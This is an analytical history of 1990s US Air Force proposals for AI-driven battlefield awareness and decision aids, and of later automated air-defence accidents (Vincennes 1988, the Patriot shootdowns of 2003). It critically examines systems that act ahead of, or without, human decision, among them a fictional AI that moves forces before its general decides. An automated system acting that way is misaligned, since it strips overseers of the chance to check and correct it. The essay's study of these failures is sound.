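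Each addition addresses a weakness in the method before it, but the neural network also introduces a new one. It classifies the tanks as harmless because their movement resembles past exercises, and an attacker can arrange that resemblance. Egypt did so in 1973, when it prepared its attack across the Suez Canal under cover of what looked like a routine exercise. The crude rule would have reported an invasion, while a network trained on earlier exercises might have classified the preparations as harmless. In the 1996 study, MITCH reports the movement even when it classifies the tanks as harmless, so a sceptical commander can question the classification.

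### Where the machine stops

Carter and colleagues divide the work using the OODA loop. MITCH observes and orients, and its users decide and act. They write that AI would take over the logical work of reducing masses of data but would not replace people in the loop. Their main reason is that MITCH's hypotheses would never all be certain enough for it to take responsibility for decisions and actions. They add that war is often illogical, and quote the Prussian military theorist Clausewitz on its "living and moral forces".

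Later, however, "Man in the Chair" predicts that by 2025 the user "may increasingly be another machine or computer", and that some missions will work better with people removed from the decision loop. It extrapolates from the shrinking decision cycles of past wars to an "OODA point", at which observation, decision and action happen almost at once. Its example is theatre missile defence, the interception of missiles aimed at forces or cities in a region. MITCH would locate the threat to within a metre, and a weapon system would engage it automatically.

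The two passages are consistent if one reads the boundary literally. The authors separate MITCH from its users, which from the opening chapter onwards include "automated targeting systems". In their design, a person decides only if the user is a person. Nothing inside MITCH would stop one of its hypotheses from triggering a weapon directly.

The study's argument from uncertainty also becomes harder to maintain, because if MITCH's conclusions are too uncertain for it to act on, passing them to another computer does not make them more certain. Missile defence is the best case for an exception, because a ballistic missile in flight is easy to tell from most other objects and a person may have only seconds to respond. But "Man in the Chair" also names cruise missiles, surface-to-air missiles, advanced aircraft, tanks and motorised infantry as reasons why forces would move towards a philosophy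 of "shoot now and ask questions later". Infantry in vehicles can be friendly, neutral or trying to surrender, and sensors often cannot distinguish these cases.

The closing scenario, set in January 2025, falls between the two positions. MITCH has pieced together signs that Iran is about to attack Iraq. It alerts the president and displays five divisions moving towards the border, along with intercepted communications that support its analysis. The next day it reports that Iran has prepared eight ballistic missiles for launch. The president orders a squadron of strike vehicles, which fly at the edge of space, to attack any Iranian force that enters Iraq and to destroy the missiles if Iran tries to fire them. MITCH then identifies five tanks crossing, and a pilot destroys them. When it detects that five of the missiles have ignited, it sends targeting data straight to the vehicles' onboard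 systems, and the vehicles destroy the missiles two seconds after ignition.

The president has made a real decision, but it is conditional and made in advance, and MITCH determines whether the conditions have been met. A pilot could not examine the evidence in two seconds, and the scenario doesn't specify whether a pilot or a computer fires at the missiles. Nobody asks whether the five tanks might have lost their way, although the paper explains at length earlier that tanks crossing a border can be harmless. In supervisory control terms, the president has planned and instructed but has little chance to monitor or intervene.

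### Choosing what to report

Even when a person makes the final decision, the system has already made many smaller ones. An appendix to the paper acknowledges that MITCH "makes decisions" about whom to push information to and in what format, and that it sets priorities when users compete for the same sensors. The paper rules out having MITCH decide on courses of action, but these smaller decisions determine which courses of action a commander thinks of.

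Suppose two commanders receive reports about the same 300 tanks. One report reads "annual exercise, as in previous years", and the other "300 tanks crossing the border, with ammunition trucks behind them". Both reports may be accurate, but the commanders are likely to give different orders.

Boyd's own account of the loop makes it hard to separate orientation from decision. Carter and colleagues cite his September 1995 briefing to the Air Force 2025 participants. An appendix to Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* describes orientation as a set of filters, formed by heritage, culture, experience and new information, which "condition action and reaction". Orientation produces a menu of responses, and deciding means choosing from it. If MITCH does the orienting, it supplies much of that menu. Boyd's final diagram also includes channels of "implicit guidance and control", through which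 orientation can guide action without a separate decision. According to the appendix, the familiar picture of four arrows in a circle oversimplifies the idea. Carter and colleagues' division of labour depends on that simpler picture, in which the loop divides cleanly into two halves.

Human intelligence officers have always filtered what commanders see, and MITCH might do it better, since it could search far more evidence than any staff. One important difference is that everyone would use the same system. With separate intelligence systems, conflicting reports at least warn the commander that something is wrong. If the president, the theatre commander and the pilot all rely on MITCH, they receive the same error, and their agreement does not show that the information is correct. "Man in the Chair" says that the system's agents would cross-check their views, as an intelligence staff does. That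 would help only if the agents did not share the same data and training.

The other difference is in how the agents learn. According to Carter and colleagues, negative feedback from the user trains an agent to behave differently. This works well if the user rejects irrelevant reports. But a commander who is convinced that the enemy will attack in the north may also reject reports of activity in the south, and the agent could learn to stop sending them. Because agents also take advice from one another, other agents could stop sending them too. Commanders can always ask for information directly, but they are unlikely to ask about an area they have stopped thinking about.

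### Teaching the machine, and learning from it

The authors recognised that MITCH would need years of human instruction, and they set out its training as a sequence:

1. People teach it objects. For a T-64 tank, a Soviet design, they specify how the tank looks, what heat and signals it gives off, how fast it moves and where armies normally use it.
2. MITCH learns links between objects. The possible combinations are almost endless, so trainers do not list them. The software searches the records of historical events for objects it knows, and works out which tend to appear together.
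3. People and machine work on abstract patterns, such as the build-up to an invasion. These involve timing, doctrine and past experience as well as physical objects. MITCH offers hypotheses, people evaluate and act on them, and trainers correct the system with the benefit of hindsight.

The last stage continues indefinitely. "Man in the Chair" proposed starting with prototypes that solved small, well-defined problems, because a system must recognise a tank reliably before it can recognise an invasion. It suggested that fusion and pattern recognition on a global scale might be the hardest part of the project, harder than building the satellites.

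The trainers would have to know a lot about objects, links and patterns, since the machine could only be as good as its instruction. But the authors also hoped that MITCH would eventually "train the trainer". Their evidence was a neural network that Chase Manhattan Bank had trained on the variables associated with fraudulent credit card purchases. When the network examined past transactions, it found that the most dubious sales were of women's shoes costing between $40 and $80. The trainers learned this from the network, since nobody had told it to look for shoes.

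The example shows that a network can find a pattern its trainers had missed, but it is less encouraging about war. A bank handles many transactions and usually finds out which were fraudulent, because customers complain. Invasions are rare, and the outcome of a warning may be ambiguous. If MITCH predicts an attack, the defenders reinforce the border and no attack comes, the warning may have been wrong or it may have worked, and trainers can't tell which unless they know what would have happened without the reinforcements. If the warning worked, a trainer who marks it as a false alarm would be teaching the system to ignore a genuine threat.

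"Man in the Chair" also presents MITCH as a tool for teaching doctrine to officers, because it would reflect the doctrine that senior leaders had used to train it. The paper predicts that leaders would sharpen their own ideas while training it. Teaching with MITCH could also spread its mistakes. Officers who learn from MITCH what an enemy attack looks like may share its blind spots when they later judge whether it has recognised an attack correctly.

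### Building trust, and the check against deception

Carter and colleagues considered acceptance just as important as technology. They wanted the intelligence agencies to break down the "stovepipes" that kept images, signals and other material in separate organisations. They also thought Americans had to become less sceptical of automated decision aids. They cited William Harmon, the general in charge of the Army's All Source Analysis System, who believed that commanders must trust automated intelligence before they will use it, or even build it.

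The solution proposed in "Man in the Chair" was a series of prototypes between 1996 and 2025. Small groups of operational users would try the most successful ones and report back. Their feedback would improve the design and let the military change course cheaply as commercial technology advanced. Users would become more accustomed to automated information with each prototype, and by the time the full system arrived, they would already have "grown to trust the system".

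Early trials with real users are sensible, and the Navy's experience with FRESH at Pearl Harbor supports the approach. But "Man in the Chair" treats trust mainly as something to increase, when users need to trust the system when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. The paper calls for detailed test cases to measure the software's performance, but it does not propose exercises in which MITCH gives users a plausible wrong answer to see if they notice. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a battle simulation in which wrong advice did more damage when the aid was usually reliable. Wrong advice from MITCH could likewise do more damage after thirty years of increasingly good prototypes.

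The plan relies on its human users to detect deception. "Man in the Chair" treats false data as especially dangerous in an automated system, where one planted item could distort a chain of conclusions. The main defence is the number and variety of sensors. To fake an armoured division, an enemy would have to produce the right images, heat and radio traffic together, and do so continuously because satellites would always be overhead. If the enemy managed this, the human user would serve as "a valuable second check".

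The first defence is strong against decoys that fool only one type of sensor. The second is weaker than it sounds, because a deception that reaches the user has already fooled many sensors and the fusion software. The user therefore sees a consistent picture with plenty of evidence behind it. A person might still know something the system does not, such as an enemy general's habit of using feints. But this takes time and independent knowledge, and the automated missions that "Man in the Chair" anticipated would have no human check at all.

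"Man in the Chair" treated physical attack as a lesser concern. It argued that destroying hundreds of small satellites would be very expensive for an enemy, and that the ground network could route traffic around damage, as Iraq's command network had done in 1991. Kelley, summing up the Air Force 2025 papers as a group, was less confident and warned that even countries without strong access to space, such as North Korea or Iraq, could significantly hinder American space systems at low cost.

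### The authors' estimates of performance

Analysts at the Air Force Institute of Technology gave the Air Force 2025 teams a common list of qualities for rating their proposed systems. Carter and colleagues filled it in for MITCH with estimates taken from the paper or from what they called "reasonable extrapolations" of its ideas. They had no prototype, and no tests supported the figures.

| Quality | What it measures | Authors' estimate for MITCH |
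|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of the Earth under observation | 100% |
| Timeliness of detection | Time between observations of a place | None (continuous) |
| Accuracy of identification | Share of correct identifications | Over 90% |
| Traceability | Share of conclusions a user can trace to evidence | 100% |
| Battlespace view | Share of relevant data included | Over 90% |
| Correlation | Match with historical data | Over 80% |
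| Decision basis | Consideration of facts, alternatives and uncertainty | Over 90% |
| Training in skills | Share of relevant military skills taught | Below 50% |

The one low score suggests that the authors did not simply give themselves the highest score on everything. The scores still describe what they wanted from MITCH and are not forecasts.

An accuracy of 90% would also be less useful than it sounds for rare events. The estimate is for identifying what the sensors detect, and judging intent is harder. But suppose MITCH could judge intent equally well, and that in a hypothetical year it examined 1,000 troop movements towards borders, of which 10 were real attacks. If it classified 90% of each kind correctly, it would warn of 9 of the 10 attacks but also raise false alarms about 99 of the 990 harmless movements. Only 9 of its 108 warnings, or about 8%, would be right. For half of them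 to be right, it would have to misjudge fewer than 1% of the harmless movements. An automated weapon that responded to every warning would fire on all 99 false alarms. A human user could investigate each warning before responding, though many would stop bothering after a few dozen false alarms.

The most important claim for human supervision is complete traceability. "Man in the Chair" promised that whenever MITCH reached a conclusion, it would display all the evidence behind it, including images, intercepted signals and reports from human sources, so that users could judge whether it was sound. The requirement is admirably clear, and the supervisor in the earlier ship example would have needed that evidence to discover that two reports came from one station.

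It would be difficult to meet in full. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of weights, so MITCH could show the president every intercepted message it had used without being able to explain why those messages outweighed the opposing evidence. The amount of evidence is another obstacle. MITCH was meant to free users from analysing "mountains" of raw data, but a user who opened all the evidence for a global conclusion would again have to work through that data.

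Secrecy would also limit traceability. The paper says MITCH would show users only what they needed to know, according to their security clearance. A squad leader warned of an ambush might therefore not be allowed to see the informant's report behind the warning. Carter and colleagues recognised that fusing secret and less secret material made it hard to decide what each user could see, but they left the problem to MITCH's future designers and still put traceability at 100%.

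## Other studies of the mid-1990s: machine advice, overload and who should command

The list of qualities that Carter and colleagues filled in for MITCH came from Air Force 2025, a much larger exercise that compared dozens of imaginary systems. Some participants wanted machines to advise on how to fight as well as describe the battlefield. Others worried more about what generals would do with so much information.

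### How Air Force 2025 scored systems that did not exist

General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force's chief of staff, ordered the study because he thought the service's long-range planning was "broken". More than 200 people took part, most of them students and faculty at Air University's two senior schools. They produced 41 papers and more than 3,300 pages, according to Air University's *Executive Summary* (1996). They first spent months listening to speakers, including science fiction writers and experts on swarming insects. A worldwide call for ideas brought in over 1,000 submissions. The organisers then formed writing teams based on the officers' experience.

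The teams tested their ideas against six imagined futures. In one, a power centred on China has overtaken a depressed United States. In another, technology has spread so widely that individuals can get weapons of mass destruction. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force 2025* (1996), Colonel Joseph Engelbrecht, who ran the study, said these futures were meant to be difficult rather than the most likely.

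Analysts from the Air Force Institute of Technology then ranked the proposals. Jackson, Jones and Lehmkuhl (1996), in *2025 Operational Analysis*, describe the method, called value-focused thinking, which begins with what the decision maker wants and scores each option against it:

1. The analysts divided "air and space dominance" into three functions: awareness, reach (getting forces into place and supplying them) and power. They divided these into 8 tasks and 29 subtasks.
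2. With the writing teams, they chose the qualities that mattered for each subtask, cutting about 1,200 suggestions to 134. Each quality had a measure, and a curve that converted performance into a score. For example, a system that identified 83% of objects correctly might score 92.
3. The students gave weights to the functions, tasks and subtasks for each future.
4. Technical and operational experts rated 43 systems on every measure. They had to agree on each rating and could not see the curves.
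5. Software calculated a weighted average for each system.

The Global Information Management System ranked first. It would gather data from every kind of sensor, analyse it and use neural networks to give each user the right type of information. A hidden, largely robotic airbase ranked second. A space-based surveillance and targeting system ranked third, and would provide most of the top system's value with much less technical difficulty. Seven of the top eight systems emphasised awareness. MITCH is not listed by name because the analysts merged overlapping information systems into composites, but the third-placed system closely resembles it. Data fusion ranked first among the technologies needed for the top 11 systems, while artificial intelligence was in the second group.

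The scoring favoured large combinations of systems, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose awareness has a weight of 0.5, power 0.3 and reach 0.2. A surveillance satellite that scores 60 for awareness and zero for power and reach gets 0.5 × 60 = 30. Adding a laser that scores 50 for power raises the total to 30 + 0.3 × 50 = 45, even if nobody knows how to build the combination. The analysis left out cost and the risk of failure, and looked only briefly at technical difficulty.

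The ranking hardly changed from one future to another, which Jackson and colleagues took as a sign that it was robust. However, they kept the weights on the 134 qualities fixed, and the officers who set the other weights had also invented the systems. The ranking is therefore better evidence of what promising officers wanted in 1996 than of what would win a war.

The analysts also noted that all of the uninhabited aircraft would operate with a human in the loop. But the writing teams considered it critical to shrink the OODA loop to a "point", and the top 11 systems included swarms of millimetre-sized attack robots. One option for these robots was "full flying/crawling autonomy". Jackson and colleagues do not explain how a person would supervise such a swarm.

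### New World Vistas and the complete picture

The USAF Scientific Advisory Board's *New World Vistas* (1995), another forecast for the Air Force, kept closer to technology that seemed feasible. One of its main headings was "global awareness". The board wanted computers to correlate data from many sources quickly and automatically, and form a complete picture of the area of operations.

*Information Operations: Wisdom Warfare for 2025* (Murphy, Bender and colleagues, 1996), an Air Force 2025 paper, drew on the board's work for many of its requirements. Software would have to find the relevant databases across incompatible networks, correlate thousands or even millions of variables, and keep working when data were incomplete or uncertain. Everyone would use maps based on one world grid, accurate to less than a metre.

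All these goals concern describing the situation. Murphy and colleagues thought commanders also needed to understand why events were happening and what to do about them, and proposed that a machine help with both.

### The machine as adviser

Murphy and colleagues define wisdom as knowledge coupled with good judgement. Their network would collect and fuse information much as MITCH would, then help with planning. It would use the current situation and an archive of past cases to forecast several possible enemy courses of action, and list the strengths and weaknesses of each. Planners would simulate their own options against each forecast, and the system would estimate the chances of success. The commander would choose and weight the criteria, such as casualties, civilian damage, time and cost, and the system would then evaluate the plans. After the operation, it would store the forecast and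 the outcome for future use.

DARPA had planned a similar sequence for its carrier battle manager in 1983. Murphy and colleagues extended the sequence to everyone from the president to a technician. They wanted it to be "nearly autonomous", updating its advice as fast as information arrived.

An invented example shows how much depends on the forecast. The system gives a 60% chance that the enemy will attack in the north, a 30% chance that it will attack in the south and a 10% chance that it will wait. The table shows how often each of two plans succeeds in simulation.

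| | Enemy attacks north (60%) | Enemy attacks south (30%) | Enemy waits (10%) | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 90% | 40% | 10% | 67% |
| Plan B | 70% | 70% | 60% | 69% |

Plan B is slightly better. But if the system had put the chance of an attack at 70% in the north and 20% in the south, Plan A would have had a 72% chance of success and Plan B still 69%. A ten-point change in a guess about the enemy's intentions reverses the recommendation, and the commander cannot easily tell which guess is right. The forecast also becomes outdated if the enemy commander learns that the Americans have chosen Plan A, because an attack in the south then becomes more attractive.

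Murphy and colleagues suggested several forecasting methods. A *Markov chain* gives a probability for each possible move from the present state to the next, which can be used to find the most likely sequence of events. A *fuzzy cognitive map* is a diagram of causes and effects that can include imprecise rules, such as that bombing a generator usually reduces its output. They also hoped that chaos theory, the mathematics of systems in which small disturbances have large effects, would show the limits within which events could develop. Knowing these limits would be more useful against surprise than knowing only the most likely outcome. They gave no example of any of these methods predicting an enemy's plan, and in their schedule they listed forecasting tools as likely to take especially long.

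Murphy and colleagues' most unusual proposal was *genius ghosting*. A commander could ask how Napoleon, Sun Tzu or a famous American airman might fight the campaign, and the system would apply that person's ideas to the present situation and simulate the results. They wanted to give commanders more options, including some an enemy would not expect, and did not claim that the system would predict what the historical figure would have done.

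That is a sensible use for a machine, because an odd suggestion does little harm if a person can reject it. But the same simulation would evaluate every ghost's plan. If it underestimated the effect of mud on tanks, it would do so for Napoleon and Sun Tzu alike, and the commander would have several plans with the same mistake.

### General Barnes and Captain Raines

The paper ends with a short story about an American intervention in a war between Guyana and Suriname in 2025. General Barnes's staff ask the system, which they call "Wiz", to design campaigns in the style of several commanders. It finds Sun Tzu's approach best overall. Barnes closes his eyes, thinks for several minutes and makes the decision himself. By then the system has ordered the smallest suitable force to move to staging areas. It has followed procedures that Barnes issued, but he is surprised at how far ahead of him it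 is.

The story also shows a person and a machine dividing a decision well. Captain Raines, who has to seize one side of a waterfall, asks for the "best" place to land his company by parachute. The system prompts him to define "best", then offers two choices. A clearing across the river gives him a 90% chance of having everyone in position an hour before the enemy arrives. A smaller site nearby would get his men there three hours ahead, but with a 40% chance of losing 15 of them in the jump. Using the system's estimates, Raines decides that the extra preparation time isn't worth the risk to his men and chooses the clearing.

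This works only if the percentages are accurate. One of Barnes's officers says the system almost never gives 0% or 100%, so that people have to take responsibility for decisions, but avoiding those extremes does not make its estimates reliable. The system puts the chance that either country has weapons of mass destruction at 2%. To check such figures, its developers would need to collect many similar estimates and see whether about 2 in every 100 turned out to be true, but as with MITCH's invasion warnings, there would be few cases to check.

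Murphy and colleagues recognised that people might rely too heavily on a system that seemed human. They said the design of the human-machine interface would deal with this, but most of what they proposed for it would make the advice easier to absorb.

### Fifty bits a second

Murphy and colleagues begin their case for better interfaces by noting that people can take in far more information than they can pass on. Human eyes can take in billions of bits a second and ears tens of thousands, but a person can pass on only about 50, usually by speaking. The 50-bit figure comes from a 1957 paper on reading rates. One of the laser links planned for MITCH would have carried 800 million times as many bits a second.

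They wanted to narrow the gap from both sides. Three-dimensional displays, "smart" glasses and sound would use more of the senses, and brain signals would let people respond faster than by talking. Officers would use a portable computer from early in their careers, and it would learn how they solved problems and filter information to suit them. Electrodes would measure the user's mental state so that the display could show less when the user was overloaded.

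Such filters might relieve a tired commander, but they would also remove information when the commander was least able to notice its absence. A better display does not eliminate the need to choose, because no interface could let a person absorb information nearly as fast as the link delivers it.

Osborne, Bethel and colleagues (1996) reported some evidence of overload in *Information Operations*, a companion paper with the same main title. A senior defence official told the students that staff in a 1995 exercise never opened 3,000 of the 30,000 messages. The figure is second-hand, from a speaker who asked not to be named, and some of those messages may not have mattered, though nobody could know which without opening them. Osborne and colleagues complained that the military usually responded to overload by adding communications links, which delivered still more messages.

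Their own, more drastic proposal was for satellites to fuse all the information and send it to a microchip implanted in the user, who would see the battlespace as a mental image. The user could judge how likely various options were to succeed and fire weapons from within the same system. This would save time but remove the analysts and staff officers who might disagree with the picture before somebody acted on it.

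### Who should use the information?

Giving everyone the same picture raises the question of who should make decisions. In the story, General Barnes can zoom in on the waterfall and see what every captain sees. He sets out the aim and leaves Raines to choose the landing site, but the technology would also let him choose it himself.

In *The Command or Control Dilemma*, Roman (1997), an Air Force lieutenant colonel, argued that armed forces have traditionally responded to better technology by centralising control, when they need to do the opposite to benefit from it. As operations speed up, more information arrives and decisions have to be made sooner, so senior commanders become a bottleneck if they have to make them all. Roman wanted a network for sharing information and a flatter hierarchy in which junior commanders made more of the decisions.

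The habit he criticised was older than computer networks. In Vietnam, battalion, brigade and even division commanders sometimes circled in helicopters above a single company and radioed instructions to its captain. They could see the ground, but the captain knew more about the fighting and had to answer several superiors.

The case of the *Mayaguez*, an American merchant ship that Cambodian forces seized in May 1975, is harder to judge. A pilot reported that the crew might be aboard a fishing boat heading for the mainland. The report reached President Ford, who decided with his advisers not to sink the boat. The crew were on it, so the president's intervention in a tactical decision turned out well. A rule that senior leaders should never intervene would be too simple, because they may understand the political stakes better than a pilot does. Roman's argument is stronger as a point about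 numbers, since a president can consider one fishing boat but not every target in a large war.

Kelley's summary of the project similarly argued that information flows best through a network that responds to users' demands, while command is a hierarchy organised around tasks. The two, Kelley wrote, need not be the same system. Other participants were keener on central control. One team described its worldwide information system as the ultimate in "centralized control and decentralized execution", in which senior commanders direct the campaign and subordinates carry it out.

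The temptation has lasted. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Refocus Command and Control*, David Deptula, a retired general and dean of the Mitchell Institute, an air-power research group, says that technology has allowed "micromanagement" of air operations from the highest levels. The institute's *Distributed Judgment* (2026) makes nearly the same recommendation as Roman, which is to share information closely across the force but leave decisions to subordinate commanders within limits set by their superior's intent. Its main reason, unlike Roman's, is that an enemy may cut the links to headquarters, leaving a unit that has to wait for permission unable to act.

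### Preparing people for machine advice

Junior officers can take over more decisions only if they know enough to make them. Kelley thought the need for better military education was perhaps the study's most fundamental insight, though an unsolicited one. He complained that classrooms had changed so little that Socrates would feel comfortable in them.

"Brilliant Warrior" criticised an education system that took officers away from their units for up to ten months and taught them with outdated methods. It proposed continuous courses over a network, with occasional visits to centres where students could experience several possible future wars. "Brilliant Force" added personal AI tutors and called for education to be available to anyone, anywhere, when they needed it. A third paper dealt more directly with overload, proposing that officers learn which information had value. It also warned that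 the reform would be slow and would not save money soon.

Murphy and colleagues also planned to use their network for training, through *virtual missions*. These simulations would give officers experiences that might otherwise take a whole career to collect, much as engineers wear out a component quickly to see how it ages. Raines's men practise this way on the flight, watching the jump, the river crossing and their own manoeuvres at twice normal speed.

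Practice of this kind should help with a known task. As preparation for judging the machine's advice, it has the same drawback as teaching officers with MITCH, since they may pick up the machine's blind spots. Murphy and colleagues' partial safeguard was to link the simulations to live exercises and check whether they matched reality. Tucholski argues in a later Air University paper that people make worse decisions as they gain access to more information, unless they have relevant training and know the environment.

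### What more data does for awareness

Mica Endsley, whose three levels of situation awareness are noticing, understanding and anticipating, examined the same ambitions in terms of human psychology. *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare* (Endsley and Jones, 1997), a report for an Air Force laboratory, began with the official goal of *information dominance*, the ability to collect, control, exploit and defend information while preventing an enemy from doing the same.

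Endsley and Jones agreed that information could be decisive. In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition wrecked the Iraqi networks that tracked aircraft and passed on orders. It also issued a new air operations plan every 72 hours, when such plans typically took weeks. They considered this speed a key part of the victory, but noted that the coalition still had trouble finding Iraq's mobile Scud missiles.

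More data can therefore give a force a more accurate picture and let it plan faster than its opponent. But Endsley and Jones argued that dominance takes far more than having more data than the enemy. Somebody or something has to turn the data into information that is relevant to each unit and arrives in time. The units' needs differ, change during the battle and depend on one another. A fighter pilot and a logistics officer, for example, may need entirely different information from the same map. Each unit then has to understand its information correctly in relation to the joint mission.

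The Gulf War command centre could handle 152,000 messages a day, nearly two every second, as well as 700,000 telephone calls. Endsley and Jones judged that people were already receiving more information than they could quickly sort and absorb, and expected the planned sensor networks to produce far more. Once people have more than they can absorb, additional data may not add to what they know, even if it improves the information in the computers.

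They mainly recommended designing systems around how people find, absorb and interpret information. To cope with the volume, they also described connecting sensors directly to the forces that fire. Some weapons would carry their own sensors and act without human help against types of threat that people had defined beforehand. People would then not need to absorb the data during the battle, but they would have to use their judgement earlier, when defining the threats.

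## Accidents in automated air defence and the training of supervisors, 1988 to 2010s

When Endsley and Jones described weapons that would act on threats people had defined beforehand, the US Army had owned one, the Patriot missile system, for over a decade. Patriot could classify targets by stored rules and fire at them automatically. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft that the software had classified as missiles. In 1988, by contrast, the crew of a Navy cruiser shot down an airliner that the ship's computers had tracked correctly.

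### What Aegis recorded and what the crew believed

On 3 July 1988, USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its captain, Will Rogers, believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was about to attack. Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that combines a long-range radar with computers, displays and missiles. Aegis recorded its data, so investigators could compare the flight with the crew's reports. The table is based on the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), an inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty.

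| | Aegis data | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Identity code | Only a code of the kind any aircraft can send | Also a military code associated with Iranian F-14s |
| Altitude | Climbing steadily, nearly 13,000 feet at missile launch | Descending, about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 385 knots | About 445 knots |
| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, just over 3 miles from its centre | Off its route and moving into an attack position |

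The mistaken identity began with equipment that queries an aircraft's transponder and displays the code it sends back. An operator selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The equipment listened for replies from a set distance, which the operator had to adjust by hand as the aircraft moved. Without that adjustment, it was still picking up signals from the airport after the airliner had left. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, and the code it displayed probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator announced an F-14 over the ship's internal voice network, and someone else labelled the track "F-14" on the large display.

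The altitude error is harder to explain. The large display could not show altitude as it changed, so operators read it as a number on their own consoles. In the last minute, the petty officer who passed on track information began reporting that the aircraft was descending, when the number on his console should have been rising. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person who is sure of a story unconsciously distorts new data to fit it. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have confused altitude with range, which was falling.

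In a 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Kristen Dotterway argued that confusion between two track numbers could also explain the crew's false reports. Aegis first labelled the airliner 4474, then changed the number to 4131. About two minutes before launch, an operator called up 4474 for five seconds and got a different aircraft, 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots, close to the false speed the crew reported. This would make the error more a result of how Aegis reused track numbers than of stress.

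Two people could then have stopped the false report. The officer advising Rogers on air threats had the correct altitude on his console but did not look. He later explained that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Rogers was watching the gunboats on the large display and relied on this officer's summary. Another officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this. Rogers had known about the aircraft for about four minutes, and had less than one minute to decide once it came within ten miles.

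The captain of USS Sides, a frigate 18 miles away, judged the same aircraft to be no threat, which shows that the available data could support the right conclusion. But the aircraft was not heading for his ship and he was not in a gun battle, so the comparison does not show that his crew was better.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive, because the aircraft was approaching and did not answer warnings. General George Crist, the commander of US forces in the region, thought it might have been pivotal. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer's data alone. The crew's version also misled the public at first. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe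 first described the airliner as diving outside its air corridor at over 500 miles an hour.

The radar and tracking computers worked as designed, but the design had faults. The query equipment did not follow the selected aircraft, and the large display did not show the aircraft's altitude, which would have contradicted what the crew believed. The crew misread or misremembered the altitude, and the air-threat adviser did not check it. Other failures came from how Rogers had divided the work. He had moved his most trusted air-defence officer next to him, which left an inexperienced officer in the post that normally provided a second check. The adviser also had to handle radio reports on both the air and surface battles.

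Fogarty recommended putting altitude on the large display, making the query equipment follow the selected track, and training crews against targets that flew like airliners. The Pentagon also promised psychological testing of Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were assigned to intercept ballistic missiles, not aircraft, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. As a British Tornado descended towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March, a nearby battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The battery's crew fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

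The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several failures that had to coincide:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were broad enough to include a descending Tornado. The British board of inquiry thought they should have been based on the threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado's transponder did not reply to the encrypted query, probably because its power supply had failed without triggering a cockpit warning.
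- The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted query, which all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace and had only a radio relay through another battery.

The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, but had little training on false alarms or threats specific to Iraq. US Central Command found that the crew had followed the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

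On 2 April, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the software had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that two batteries had made the same misidentification and that soldiers had violated launch procedures, though the published summary did not explain how. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, noted that officials took more than 20 months to release the summary.

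The second battery's detection was worth much less as confirmation than it may have seemed if both detections had the same cause, as with the two reports about the ship in the earlier example. Batteries of the same type use similar radars and software, and Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan's *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* describes a known fault in which Patriots operating close together produced false targets on each other's screens.

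### Who, or what, fired?

A Patriot can run in semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve a launch, or in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes the manufacturer's description of automatic mode as "man-in-the-loop (human) override", although a person who can only override the system is usually said to be "on the loop".

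Accounts of the 2003 accidents differ on the role of the automatic mode. Cummings and colleagues attribute the accidents to this mode, which they say crews normally used and which gave operators about 15 seconds to veto a launch. The British board, which had witness statements from the Americans and is the better source on the Tornado, found that the Patriot crew launched the missile that hit it. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) gives a different sequence for the F/A-18. After the first accident, crews had kept their launchers on standby. When the false missile appeared, a commander ordered the launchers to "ready", and the system, still in automatic mode, fired at once. If this is right, a person decided to fire in the Tornado accident but not in the F/A-18 accident, and both began with an error in the machine's classification.

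A Defense Science Board report on Patriot's performance (2005) called the operating protocol "largely automatic" and a poor match for the conditions. Designers had prepared Patriot for heavy missile attacks, in which most fast objects coming towards a battery would be hostile. In Iraq, its batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, a hypothetical rate, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong.

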